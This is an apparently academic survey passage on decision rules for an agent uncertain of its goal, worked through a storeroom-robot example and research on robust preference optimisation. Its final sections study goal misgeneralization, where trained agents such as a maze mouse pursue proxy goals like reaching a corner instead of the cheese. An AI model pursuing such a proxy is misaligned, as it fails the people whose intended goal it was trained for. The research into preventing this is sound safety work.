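A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent does not choose can change its choice. Suppose the robot could also wrap everything in foam and bolt it to the shelves, which is worth −10 under G1 and G2 but 10 under G3. The best value under G3 rises from 1 to 10, which raises Careful's largest regret to 10. Leave's stays at 9 and Foam's is 20, so the robot now picks Leave, even though the values of Leave and Careful have not changed. Averaging and maximin avoid this problem because they score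 each action independently.

Randomising can reduce the largest expected regret. If the robot picks Fast with probability $p$ and Careful otherwise, its expected regret is $4(1-p)$ under G1, $5(1-p)$ under G2 and $1+6p$ under G3. The largest of these is minimised when $5(1-p) = 1+6p$, which gives $p = 4/11$ and a regret of 35/11, about 3.2. No other lottery over the three actions does better. Suppose G2 has probability 6/11 and G3 has probability 5/11. Fast and Careful then both have an average regret of 35/11, and Leave has 42/11, so every lottery has an average regret of at least 35/11, and its largest expected regret is at least as high as that average.

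This lower figure applies before the coin toss. Afterwards, the robot carries out either Fast, which could lose 7, or Careful, which could lose 5. A shopkeeper with a hundred storerooms might reasonably care about the average, but one with a single room full of glass may see little benefit in tossing a coin.

### Zero points and common scales

Maximin switched from Leave to Careful when every entry under G1 fell by 10. It makes the same switch when every entry under G3 rises by 5, because the lowest values of Fast, Careful and Leave become −1, 3 and 1. The other two rules are unaffected, because every average rises by the same amount and every regret stays the same.

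Multiplying the original G3 column by ten changes the averages to −14 for Fast, 3 for Careful and 4 for Leave. The largest regrets become 70, 10 and 9, respectively, so both averaging and minimax regret switch to Leave.

Averaging and minimax regret therefore need a common scale, so that one point under G3 matters as much as one point under G1. Maximin compares the levels themselves, so it also needs a common zero point. For example, if we add 5 to the G3 column and then divide the column by ten, maximin goes back to choosing Leave. Ranking the actions under each goal doesn't provide a common scale or a common zero point.

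Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, describe a similar problem in finance. In expected utility theory, $u$ and $100u$ express the same preferences. One well-known formula calculates how much of an uncertain income to spend now. It adds an amount of money to a utility, so replacing $u$ with $100u$ changes the result. Wu and Xu avoid this by measuring both terms in utility.

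One way to set a zero point is to measure each action against a benchmark. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, score an option by its smallest gain over a benchmark across all the candidate goals. Adding a constant to a goal then has no effect, because the constant cancels out. But the benchmark always scores zero, so another option can win only if it beats the benchmark under every candidate goal. No storeroom action beats another under every candidate goal, so the rule picks whichever action is the benchmark, whether that is Leave, Careful or Fast.

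If every candidate goal places a value on money, money can serve as the common scale. *Addressing Model Ambiguity in the Expected Utility Framework* (Delage, 2014) considers an investor whose utility function is only partly known. Taking the worst case over all functions that fit what is known is meaningless, because subtracting any constant from one of them gives another that fits, so the worst case is minus infinity. Fixing $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ removes that problem, but the worst-case rule then ignores risk between these two points, even though it was meant to be cautious. A risk-averse investor's utility curve bends downwards, so between the two points it can never lie below the straight line joining them. That line is therefore the worst case, and it is the utility function of an investor who cares only about the average return.

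Delage instead uses the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount of money the investor would find as good as the gamble. Rescaling $u$ or adding a constant to it does not change this amount, so certainty equivalents under different utilities are comparable. The rule picks the investment whose lowest certainty equivalent is highest. The storeroom robot could do the same if it knew how much the shopkeeper would pay for each result under each candidate goal.

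### Proposals from moral philosophy

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is correct. A theory based only on welfare and one that forbids lying may have no common unit for measuring how good or bad an action is.

William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. Each theory gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, and the agent averages these degrees, weighted by its confidence in each theory. This is the averaging rule again, and it works only where the theories share a scale. The rule also lets an unlikely theory with very high stakes override all the others. Suppose the robot gives G3 a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between G1 and G2. If the G3 column is multiplied by 350, Leave has the highest average, at 4.49 against 4.46 for Careful. Some philosophers accept this result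 where the stakes really are that high. It is harder to say what would make 350 the right multiplier.

*Variance normalisation*, which MacAskill and Ord defended with Owen Cotton-Barratt, constructs a common scale by shifting and rescaling each theory's values so that their average over the options is 0 and their variance is 1. The aim is to give equally probable theories equal influence. In the storeroom, the standard deviations are 3.68 for G1, 2.94 for G2 and 3.09 for G3. After normalisation, the averages are 0.38 for Fast, 0.10 for Careful and −0.47 for Leave, so the robot picks Fast. Multiplying G3's values by ten no longer changes the choice.

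The result now depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the robot could also fill the room with more boxes, worth −20 under G1 and G2 and 0 under G3. Leave dominates this option, so nobody would choose it. But adding it greatly increases the variance of G1 and G2, so normalisation scales those goals down and the robot switches from Fast to Careful. A second objection is that goals may really differ in how much is at stake. If an empty room would mildly please the shopkeeper but broken stock would ruin them, equalising the variances discards that information.

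Nick Bostrom and Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, so they can concede on issues that matter little under their theory in return for support on others. This needs no common scale, because each delegate compares outcomes only by their own theory. But the result depends heavily on the rules. In the storeroom example, a simple majority vote picks Fast by two to one, however much G3 would lose.

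Bargaining gives a different answer, which depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the fallback is Leave, the delegate for G3 refuses every change, since Leave is the best action under that goal. If the fallback is instead to let a randomly drawn delegate decide, the robot would pick Fast with probability 2/3 and Leave with probability 1/3, which is worth 7 under G1, 5.67 under G2 and −3.67 under G3. All three delegates would prefer a lottery that picks Fast with probability 4/7 and Careful with probability 3/7, because it is worth 8.29, 5.86 and −3.43. Using a parliament replaces the problem of comparing goals with that of choosing a procedure, and its supporters have not settled on one.

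### Averaging when the agent cannot learn its goal

Averaging has a further consequence for an agent that will learn nothing more about its goal. Because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, averaging over rewards gives

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[V_r(\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f^\pi(s,a)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]\, f^\pi(s,a) = V_{\bar r}(\pi)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward function. The agent can replace its whole distribution over goals by this one function and choose exactly the same policy. In the storeroom, the mean goal gives 4 to Fast, 3 to Careful and 1 to Leave. A robot that is unsure between G1, G2 and G3 will behave just like one that is certain of the mean goal. Uncertainty does not make it careful unless the averages already favour care.

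The middle step of the calculation takes $f^\pi$ out of the average, which is valid only if the frequencies are the same whichever goal is right. They differ if the agent sees evidence about the goal and acts on it. A robot that learned the goal before starting would pick Fast under G1 and G2 and Leave under G3, for an average of 6.33 instead of 4. Asking about the goal could therefore raise the average by at most 2.33.

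The step also fails if beliefs about the goal and the world are connected. For example, the shopkeeper may be more likely to care about breakages when the boxes contain glass. The robot then has to average over each combination of goal and contents, because the mean reward and the average breakage rate don't capture the link between goal and contents.

Using only the mean goal doesn't work for the other rules either. Maximin, for example, picks Fast when applied to the mean goal but Leave when applied to the three candidate goals.

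### When a goal and its reverse are both possible

Minimax regret depends on the scale of each goal, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version that does not. Dividing regret by the best achievable value would remove the effect of scale, but the answer would then change whenever someone added a constant to the reward. Turner instead divides by the gap between the best and worst achievable values:

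$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi \mid R) = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\min}}$$

This *proportional regret* is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and it doesn't change if the reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Under G1, G2 and G3, Fast has values of 0, 0 and 1; Careful has 0.44, 0.71 and 0.14; and Leave has 1, 1 and 0. Careful has the smallest maximum, even if G3 is multiplied by ten. Like variance normalisation, the measure treats all goals as having equal stakes and depends on which options are available.

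Turner then proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If the candidates include a reward $R$ and its reverse $-R$, and the agent's choices make any difference to $R$, then every policy has a proportional regret of at least one half under one of them. The proof takes two lines. Reversing the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so

$$\text{PropRegret}(\pi \mid -R) = 1 - \text{PropRegret}(\pi \mid R)$$

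and of any two numbers that add up to 1, at least one is one half or more. For instance, suppose the shopkeeper might want the room either emptied or kept as full as possible, with values of −10, −6 and −1 for the second goal. Careful has a proportional regret of 4/9 under the first and 5/9 under the second. The robot can get exactly one half under both by tossing a fair coin between Fast and Leave, but it can do no better.

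Rescaled or shifted versions of $-R$ have the same effect. The theorem therefore covers an agent that knows only that each state's reward lies between two bounds, since any such reward can be reversed and shifted to fit between the same bounds. Here a worst-case rule gives almost no guidance. A real instruction usually excludes exact opposites. For example, someone who says "clear the storeroom" probably does not want it filled. With only the three original candidates, the lottery of 4/11 on Fast and 7/11 on Careful has a largest proportional regret of 5/11, slightly below one half.

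Correcting the agent later can also reduce the loss. Turner supposes that after $t$ steps a supervisor can switch the agent to the best policy for the intended goal, and that the agent can always return to its starting state within $k$ steps. Its proportional regret is then at most $1 - \gamma^{t+k}$ for any reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a correction after ten steps and a return within five, the bound is about 14%. It does not apply if the supervisor cannot make the switch or if the agent has already done something irreversible.

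### Building the set of goals from a person's choices

Much depends on which goals are in the candidate set, and operations researchers have a method for building it from a person's answers. In *preference robust optimisation*, the agent keeps every utility function consistent with those answers and picks the option whose worst case across those functions is best. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of worst-case utility back to Maccheroni, one of the economists behind the multi-utility theorem.

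Armbruster and Delage (2014), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, made the method practical for a wide range of problems. They begin with general facts about the person, such as an aversion to risk, and add the person's choices between pairs of lotteries. If someone prefers lottery $W_k$ to lottery $Y_k$, the agent keeps only the utilities for which

$$\mathbb{E}[u(W_k)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y_k)]$$

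This condition is linear in the values that $u$ assigns to the outcomes, so a computer can search the remaining set efficiently. To allow for mistaken answers, Delage lets the person's choices violate these inequalities by a limited total amount.

The storeroom robot could use the same kind of question by asking the shopkeeper whether she would rather have Careful or a fair coin toss between Fast and Leave. She prefers the toss only under G2, so if she chooses it, G2 is the only candidate left and the robot should pick Fast. If she prefers Careful, G1 and G3 remain. The robot would then still pick Leave under maximin and Careful under minimax regret, though Careful's largest regret falls from 5 to 4.

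Delage tested the method on simulated investors with weekly returns from 350 companies between 1993 and 2011. Each investor divided money among ten assets for the following week and answered up to 80 questions about pairs of gambles. The table gives the certainty equivalent of the chosen portfolio under the investor's true utility, in percentage points:

| Utility used to choose the portfolio | 5 questions | 20 questions | 80 questions |
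|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve fitted to the answers | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Piecewise linear curve fitted to the answers | −0.60 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Worst case over all risk-averse utilities that fit | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Worst case, with a further restriction on the curve's shape | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| True utility | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The exponential curve has the wrong shape for this investor, and its results do not improve with more answers. The worst-case methods improve steadily and do better than the exponential curve after 20 questions. After five questions they do worse, because so many utilities still fit the answers that the worst of them is a poor basis for a decision. A single fitted piecewise linear curve does far worse than the worst-case methods at that stage, which suggests that relying on one arbitrary candidate is riskier than being too cautious about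 many.

### Reducing excessive caution

A large candidate set makes worst-case rules very cautious. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, reduce this caution by shrinking the set around a best guess. They describe a utility function by how much it rises between successive amounts of money. Each answer about preferences rules out part of the set of possible rises, and a central point of what remains is the best guess. For each rise, a range of values around that guess still fits the answers.

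Their simpler scheme limits how many rises the adversary can move away from their central values. If there are nine rises and the limit is three, the adversary moves the three that do the most damage and leaves the other six at their central values. The alternative scheme lets the adversary move every rise, but some further than others. A parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor, controls the total movement allowed. With nine rises and $\gamma = 0.5$, the adversary can move one rise across its whole range, the next across 71% of its range, and so on down to 33%. The adversary chooses which rises get the larger shares. At $\gamma = 1$ every rise has its full range, and the result is ordinary maximin.

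Both schemes lose the guarantee that made planning for the worst case attractive. The original set contains the true utility if the answers are correct and the curve is detailed enough, but the smaller set may omit it even then. Zhang and colleagues say that the graded scheme reduces this risk but does not remove it. A robot that treated G3 as too far from its best guess would face the same risk, because it would no longer guard against breakages.

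Zhang and colleagues tested the graded scheme on portfolios of ten financial indices. They chose each month's portfolio from the previous 24 months of returns and tracked the results from January 2017 to December 2019, using three made-up investors who had each answered 50 questions. For two of them, wealth stayed close to what the true utility would have produced at every level of caution tested. For the third, who was averse to risk throughout, wealth departed noticeably from that benchmark under full caution but stayed closer at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. In a comparison using 30 questions and an older method of asking them, full caution lowered final wealth when the researchers knew only a limit on how steep the utility curve could be. Moderate caution gave steadier results. The test covered a single three-year stretch of market history, so it provides little evidence about rare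 events, which are the main reason for using a worst-case rule.

### Rules between the average and the worst case

A *percentile criterion* ranks actions by the value each will reach with a chosen probability. With equal weights on the three goals, Fast has a two-thirds probability of being worth at least 8. At the same probability, Careful is worth at least 3 and Leave at least 1. A robot that must be 60% sure therefore picks Fast. If it must be 90% sure, it has to count the worst goal as well, so it picks Leave. Regan and Boutilier note that percentile criteria can be less pessimistic than maximin but give no bound on performance. For example, at the 60% level, the robot would still pick Fast if Fast's value under G3 were −6,000.

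*Conditional value at risk* takes the size of bad results into account by averaging over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. Financial analysts normally apply it to uncertain returns, but here the uncertainty is about the goal. If $V$ is the value of an action under a randomly drawn goal, the formula that Wu and Xu give for returns becomes

$$\max_x \left\{ x - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x - V,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

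With $\alpha = 2/3$ and equal weights, this is the average over an action's two worst goals. Fast gets 1 (the average of −6 and 8), Careful gets 1.5, and Leave gets 1, so the robot picks Careful. As $\alpha$ rises from near 0 to 1, the rule moves from maximin to plain averaging. It picks Leave when $\alpha$ is below 1/2, Careful between 1/2 and 3/4, and Fast above 3/4. The percentile criterion switches from Fast to Leave without ever picking Careful.

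The same number is also the lowest average the action could have if no goal's true probability were more than $1/\alpha$ times the stated one. With $\alpha = 2/3$, each goal's probability could be anything up to one half, so choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how far to trust the stated probabilities.

Hu and colleagues work directly with a set of possible probabilities. In their example, Hannah, whose taste varies, is choosing between two jackets. Jacket A is worth 0.9 to her in one mood and 0.4 in the other, and jacket B is worth 0.5 in both. Pure maximin picks B. But if her past shopping shows that the first mood occurs at least half the time, the average value of A is at least 0.65, so A is the better choice. Ordinary preference robust optimisation would also fail here, because no single utility function fits all her changing answers and the candidate set would be empty. Hu and colleagues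 estimate the set of probabilities by repeatedly resampling a small number of observed preferences.

In the storeroom example, suppose the robot knows only that G3's probability is at most $q$. The worst average is $8 - 14q$ for Fast, $3 - 3q$ for Careful and 1 for Leave. Fast is the best choice if $q$ is below 5/11, Careful between 5/11 and 2/3, and Leave above 2/3. The robot does not need an exact probability for each goal, and in many cases a rough upper limit for the most dangerous one is enough. It still needs to score all the goals on a common scale, because multiplying the G3 column by ten lowers the value of $q$ above which it should abandon Fast from 5/11 to about 0.08.

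## Keeping regret small in planning and in training

The storeroom table has three rows, but a robot that acts over many steps has far too many policies to list. With ten states and five actions, there are 9,765,625 policies that never randomise. Regan and Boutilier find a minimax regret policy without listing them, by searching over visitation frequencies. Their method also helps identify which questions about the goal are worth asking. Minimax regret can also guide training, where an agent may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

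### Computing a minimax regret policy

Regan and Boutilier describe the candidate rewards $\mathcal{R}$ by linear inequalities, such as a lower and an upper limit on each reward. They then solve

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{f,\,\delta}\quad & \delta \\ \text{subject to}\quad & r\cdot g - r\cdot f \le \delta \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and every } g \in \mathcal{F} \\ & f \in \mathcal{F} \end{aligned}$$

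where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of visitation frequencies that some policy can produce. Each constraint pairs a candidate reward $r$ with a rival policy $g$, and requires that the rival beat $f$ by no more than $\delta$ under that reward.

There are infinitely many such pairs, but most are redundant. For any one reward, only the best rival matters, and the largest regret always occurs at a corner of $\mathcal{R}$. Even so, 50 rewards with two limits each give $2^{50}$ corners, more than a thousand trillion. Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only as they need them, using a technique called Benders' decomposition:

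1. Solve a *master problem*, which finds the best policy against the pairs collected so far.
2. Solve a *subproblem*, which holds that policy fixed and searches all candidate rewards and rivals for the pair that gives it the largest regret.
3. If this regret is higher than the master problem's figure, add the pair as a new constraint and repeat. If the two figures agree, stop.

Here is the loop for the storeroom, starting from Fast:

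| Round | Policy from the master problem | Master problem's regret | Largest regret found | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 0 | 7 | G3, with rival Leave |
| 2 | Leave | 0 | 9 | G1, with rival Fast |
| 3 | Fast 30%, Careful 70% | 2.8 | 3.5 | G2, with rival Fast |
| 4 | Fast 36%, Careful 64% | 3.18 | 3.18 | none |

The loop ends at the lottery found earlier, with 4/11 on Fast and 7/11 on Careful. In each round, the master problem gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because it leaves out some constraints, and the subproblem gives an upper bound, because it finds the largest regret of a policy the robot could use. Stopping after round 3 would therefore place the answer between 2.8 and 3.5. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random problems, the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds, and the loop needed few constraints overall.

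Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem. The master problem is an ordinary linear programme with a few extra constraints, but the subproblem multiplies an unknown reward by an unknown rival policy. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which records whether the rival takes that action in that state. The result is a mixed integer programme whose solution time grows faster than the number of states, so the exact method works only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

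Regan and Boutilier's shortcut lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The solution still contains a valid candidate reward, and solving an ordinary Markov decision process with that reward gives a rival policy. On random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the shortcut may miss the worst pair of reward and rival policy, so the loop can stop too early and report a regret that is too low. The reported regret is therefore not a guarantee, which would require an upper limit on the loss.

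Oh and Kim instead give a faster way to list every policy that is best for at least one candidate reward. These are the only rivals an adversary needs, and once they are listed, finding the worst reward for each is a linear programme. The rewards for which a given policy is best form a region with flat sides. The algorithm starts in one region, finds its boundaries, crosses each one to reach the neighbouring policy, and continues until it finds no new policies. They report speed-ups of orders of magnitude over an earlier method, but the running time still grows in proportion to the number of policies listed, which can be extremely large.

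### Which rewards to ask about

When the smallest achievable regret is still too high, the agent needs to know more about the goal. Regan and Boutilier use *bound queries*, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward $r(s,a)$ is at least some number $b$. They set $b$ halfway between the current limits on that reward, so either answer halves the range. The question can also be posed as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so that the user doesn't have to think in numbers.

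In the storeroom, asking whether Fast is worth at least 2 would settle the robot's choice. A yes would leave G1 and G2, which both favour Fast, and a no would leave only G3. Asking whether Leave is worth at least 1 would not rule out any goal, because the answer is yes under all three.

Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing the next question. The simple way is to ask about the state and action whose reward has the widest range of possible values. The other, which they call the current solution strategy, multiplies each range by how often the current policy or its worst rival takes that action in that state, whichever is more, and asks about the reward with the highest product. It uses these counts because learning about a reward that neither policy collects would leave the regret unchanged. For example, suppose one reward has a range of 10 but neither policy collects it more than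 0.1 times, while another has a range of 2 and one of the policies collects it 3 times. The products are 1 and 6, so the agent asks about the second reward.

They tested both strategies on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards per problem. With the current solution strategy, the minimax regret policy reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served mainly to prove it. At the end, the reward ranges still had 68% of their original total width. The strategy that asks about the widest range first cut the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. Much of what the agent doesn't know about a goal therefore doesn't affect what it should do.

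A second test concerned a computing centre that shares three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. The problem had 900 state-action pairs, and learning a server's true utility for a single allocation takes intensive computation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. When the agent instead computed maximin policies and chose questions by how often those policies collected each reward, its questions covered 68% of the pairs. In the random problems, the minimax regret policies did better than the maximin policies even on the maximin measure, except at the very start, because the agent had asked more useful questions.

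These results depend on a simulated user whose true reward lies within the original limits and who answers every question correctly. Regan and Boutilier leave to later work users who make mistakes or who confuse a state's reward with the value of what it leads to. One wrong answer could remove the intended goal from the candidate set, and the computed regret might then fall to zero while the real loss remained large.

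### One goal throughout, or a new one at each step

In the regret programme, an adversary picks one reward function and keeps it for the whole plan. Many robust planning methods instead let the adversary pick again at every step. This is easier to calculate because the agent can work backwards from the last step and solve a small worst-case problem each time. Regan and Boutilier reject that approach for regret because it gives the adversary too much power.

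Suppose the robot has two identical storerooms to deal with, one after the other, and their values simply add up. Plans that leave a room uncleared never come out best, which leaves the following:

| Plan | Regret under G1, G2, G3 | Largest regret if one goal applies throughout | Largest regret if the goal can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful in both rooms | 8, 10, 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast in one, Careful in the other | 4, 5, 8 | 8 | 12 |
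| Fast in both rooms | 0, 0, 14 | 14 | 14 |

If the shopkeeper has one fixed goal, the robot should clear one room quickly and the other carefully. Rushing causes regret only under G3, and care causes it mainly under G1 and G2, so doing one of each limits the regret under any single goal. An adversary who can change the goal between rooms can apply G3 to the rushed room and G2 to the careful one, so that both choices cause regret. The robot then chooses Careful twice and accepts a regret of 10 to guard against a shopkeeper who wants one thing in one room and the opposite in the next.

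Planning for a fixed goal has a drawback too. Suppose the robot does the first room carefully, intending to do the second quickly. If it then calculates its regret for the second room alone, it will choose Careful again, and its maximum regret will be 10. To carry out the better plan, it has to keep counting what it gave up in the first room.

Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, show that the same problem affects maximin. They describe an investor who divides money between two assets in each of two periods and wants the highest worst-case utility. There are two candidate utility functions for a return $y$ between 0 and 1:

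$$u^1(y) = \min\{3y,\ 0.5y+0.5\}, \qquad u^2(y) = 2y - y^2$$

In the first period, asset 1 returns 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. After a poor first period, it returns 0.6 for certain. After a good one, it returns 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. An investor who puts everything in asset 1 has these expected utilities:

| Situation | Under $u^1$ | Under $u^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.45 | 0.48 |
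| Second period, after a poor first | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Second period, after a good first | 0.85 | 0.82 |

An adversary who must choose before seeing how the first period turns out chooses $u^1$. The second period is then worth 0.825 on average, and the total is 1.275. If the adversary can wait, it chooses $u^1$ after a poor first period and $u^2$ after a good one. This lowers the second period's average worth to 0.81 and the total to 1.26.

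The best plan against the adversary who cannot wait is to hold only asset 1 in both periods. Suppose the first period goes well and the investor then solves the problem again. Now $u^2$ is the worse of the two, and moving 20% of the money to asset 2 raises the worst case from 0.82 to 0.84. The investor therefore abandons a plan that was optimal at the start, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent. At the start, the low value of $u^2$ after a good first period didn't matter because its higher value after a poor one outweighed it.

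Liu, Chen and Xu avoid the inconsistency by letting the candidate utilities depend on what has happened so far and letting the adversary choose separately for each history. They call the resulting set *rectangular*. The worst case over the whole plan then splits into a worst case for each stage, and under some technical conditions the investor can work backwards with

$$V_t = \max_{x_t}\ \inf_{u_t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(\text{reward at stage } t) + V_{t+1}\big]$$

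where $x_t$ is the decision at stage $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ is the worst-case value of everything after it.

This assumption is also more realistic when preferences change with circumstances. Liu, Chen and Xu give the examples of an investor who becomes more cautious after hard times and someone deciding whether to wear a mask before and during the COVID-19 epidemic. But if a shopkeeper's wishes are settled, the assumption makes the robot guard against sequences of goals that nobody holds. Assuming one fixed goal avoids this excess caution, but it makes the problem harder to solve and requires the agent to keep to its original plan.

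### Goals that are not a sum of rewards

The methods so far assume that a policy's value is a sum of rewards times visitation frequencies. Some goals do not have this form. For example, a robot mapping a building should spread its visits evenly, so the value of a visit to one room depends on how often the robot visits the others. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, published in August, extend worst-case training to such goals. They write the cost of a policy as $f_\xi(\lambda_\theta)$, where $\lambda_\theta$ is the visitation frequencies of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\xi$ describes which goal is right. Training then aims at

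$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi \in \Xi}\ f_\xi(\lambda_\theta)$$

with $\Xi$ as the set of candidate goals. If $f$ is minus the sum of rewards times frequencies, this is ordinary maximin over reward functions.

It also covers training with a safety limit. Suppose the storeroom robot must keep its expected breakages below a threshold $\tau$. It then minimizes the time it takes plus $\xi$ times the excess of expected breakages over $\tau$. If the robot exceeds the limit, the adversary raises $\xi$ until the time saved by breaking things no longer outweighs the penalty. If the robot stays below the limit, the adversary sets $\xi$ to zero. A fixed limit and an uncertain weight therefore lead to the same mathematical problem, provided that some policy keeps expected breakages strictly below $\tau$ and $\Xi$ includes a large enough weight.

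When $f$ is strongly concave in $\xi$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, the algorithm alternates between several steps that make the goal worse for the current policy and one step that improves the policy. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that this approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps, if the gradient estimates are accurate enough. But $f$ is linear in $\xi$ for a plain reward or a safety weight, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover either case unless someone adds curvature.

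Without concavity, the alternating steps can cycle instead of converging. A second algorithm adds a penalty for moving far from a recent reference point and looks one step ahead before each update. It also converges to a stationary point, but the proof assumes that the gradients point, on the whole, towards at least one solution.

A stationary point is not necessarily the policy with the best worst case. The experiments also tested only whether the algorithms converge, not how the trained policies perform when the goal turns out to be different. In one, the researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-70m, to be helpful within a safety limit, and the objective fell and then levelled off. The other used a small artificial problem with changing features.

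The framework protects against high cost, not high regret, so it can be as over-cautious as maximin. Regret could be used as the cost, but then neither theorem would apply, because both proofs need smooth gradients. Regret is a convex function of the reward, with sharp corners wherever the best policy changes.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

In all these methods, someone gives the agent a set of candidate goals. An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives only rewards, and several goals may explain them equally well. The coin-collecting agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level instead. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that minimising regret over training situations can prevent this failure.

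Their main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". They call going to the corner a proxy goal, though nobody has stated it as a goal. Each maze layout is a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal achieves a value more than $C$ below the best possible for the intended goal.

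Standard training aims to maximise average value over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice falls short by a small amount $\epsilon$, on a scale where the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share afterwards, with all other levels non-distinguishing. By the first theorem, if $\alpha \le \epsilon$, some policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best training average but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and loses more than $\beta C$ under the intended goal.

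To see why, take a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal everywhere and does badly for the intended goal on each distinguishing level. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $C$ is 0.8. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 in training, which is too little for training to rule it out. If the cheese is outside the corner in every later maze, the mouse loses more than 0.8. The theorem doesn't show that training will end with such a policy, only that it can.

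Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mix with an adversary who chooses the levels. The reward function stays the same throughout. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

and the adversary picks the levels where this is largest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner.

According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable loses at most $\epsilon$ under the intended goal, whatever mix of levels it meets later. The proof assumes the policy can see which level it is in. An ideal policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level, and therefore in every mix of them. If the agent can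 see only part of the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the bound grows accordingly. The bound also grows in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

An adversary that minimised the agent's score would be less useful. It could choose mazes whose walls cut off the cheese, where every policy scores zero and the mouse learns nothing about which goal to pursue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on levels chosen for low scores can let the agent learn the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward under any policy. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing mazes with unreachable cheese, because no policy could have done better in them.

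### Results in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only. The table shows how common those levels had to be before ordinary training on a fixed mix learned the intended goal:

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
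|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and skilfully pursued the proxy goal on the others. The share needed depends on the task. In a version of the coin game, earlier researchers found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough.

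The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and train on those. One method, PLR⊥, can only store levels it draws from the original mix. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed even fewer.

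Each method needs an estimate of the best possible score in a level, usually the highest score the agent has achieved there. The researchers also tried using the exact best score, calculated by a program that solves each maze. With exact scores, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

With the usual estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests world. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests. An agent rarely reaches a high score in the distinguishing levels by chance, so its best past score is too low, and so is the regret estimated from it. The adversary then neglects these levels, which matter most. Regret can be calculated exactly for a small maze, but for most real tasks nobody knows the best achievable score.

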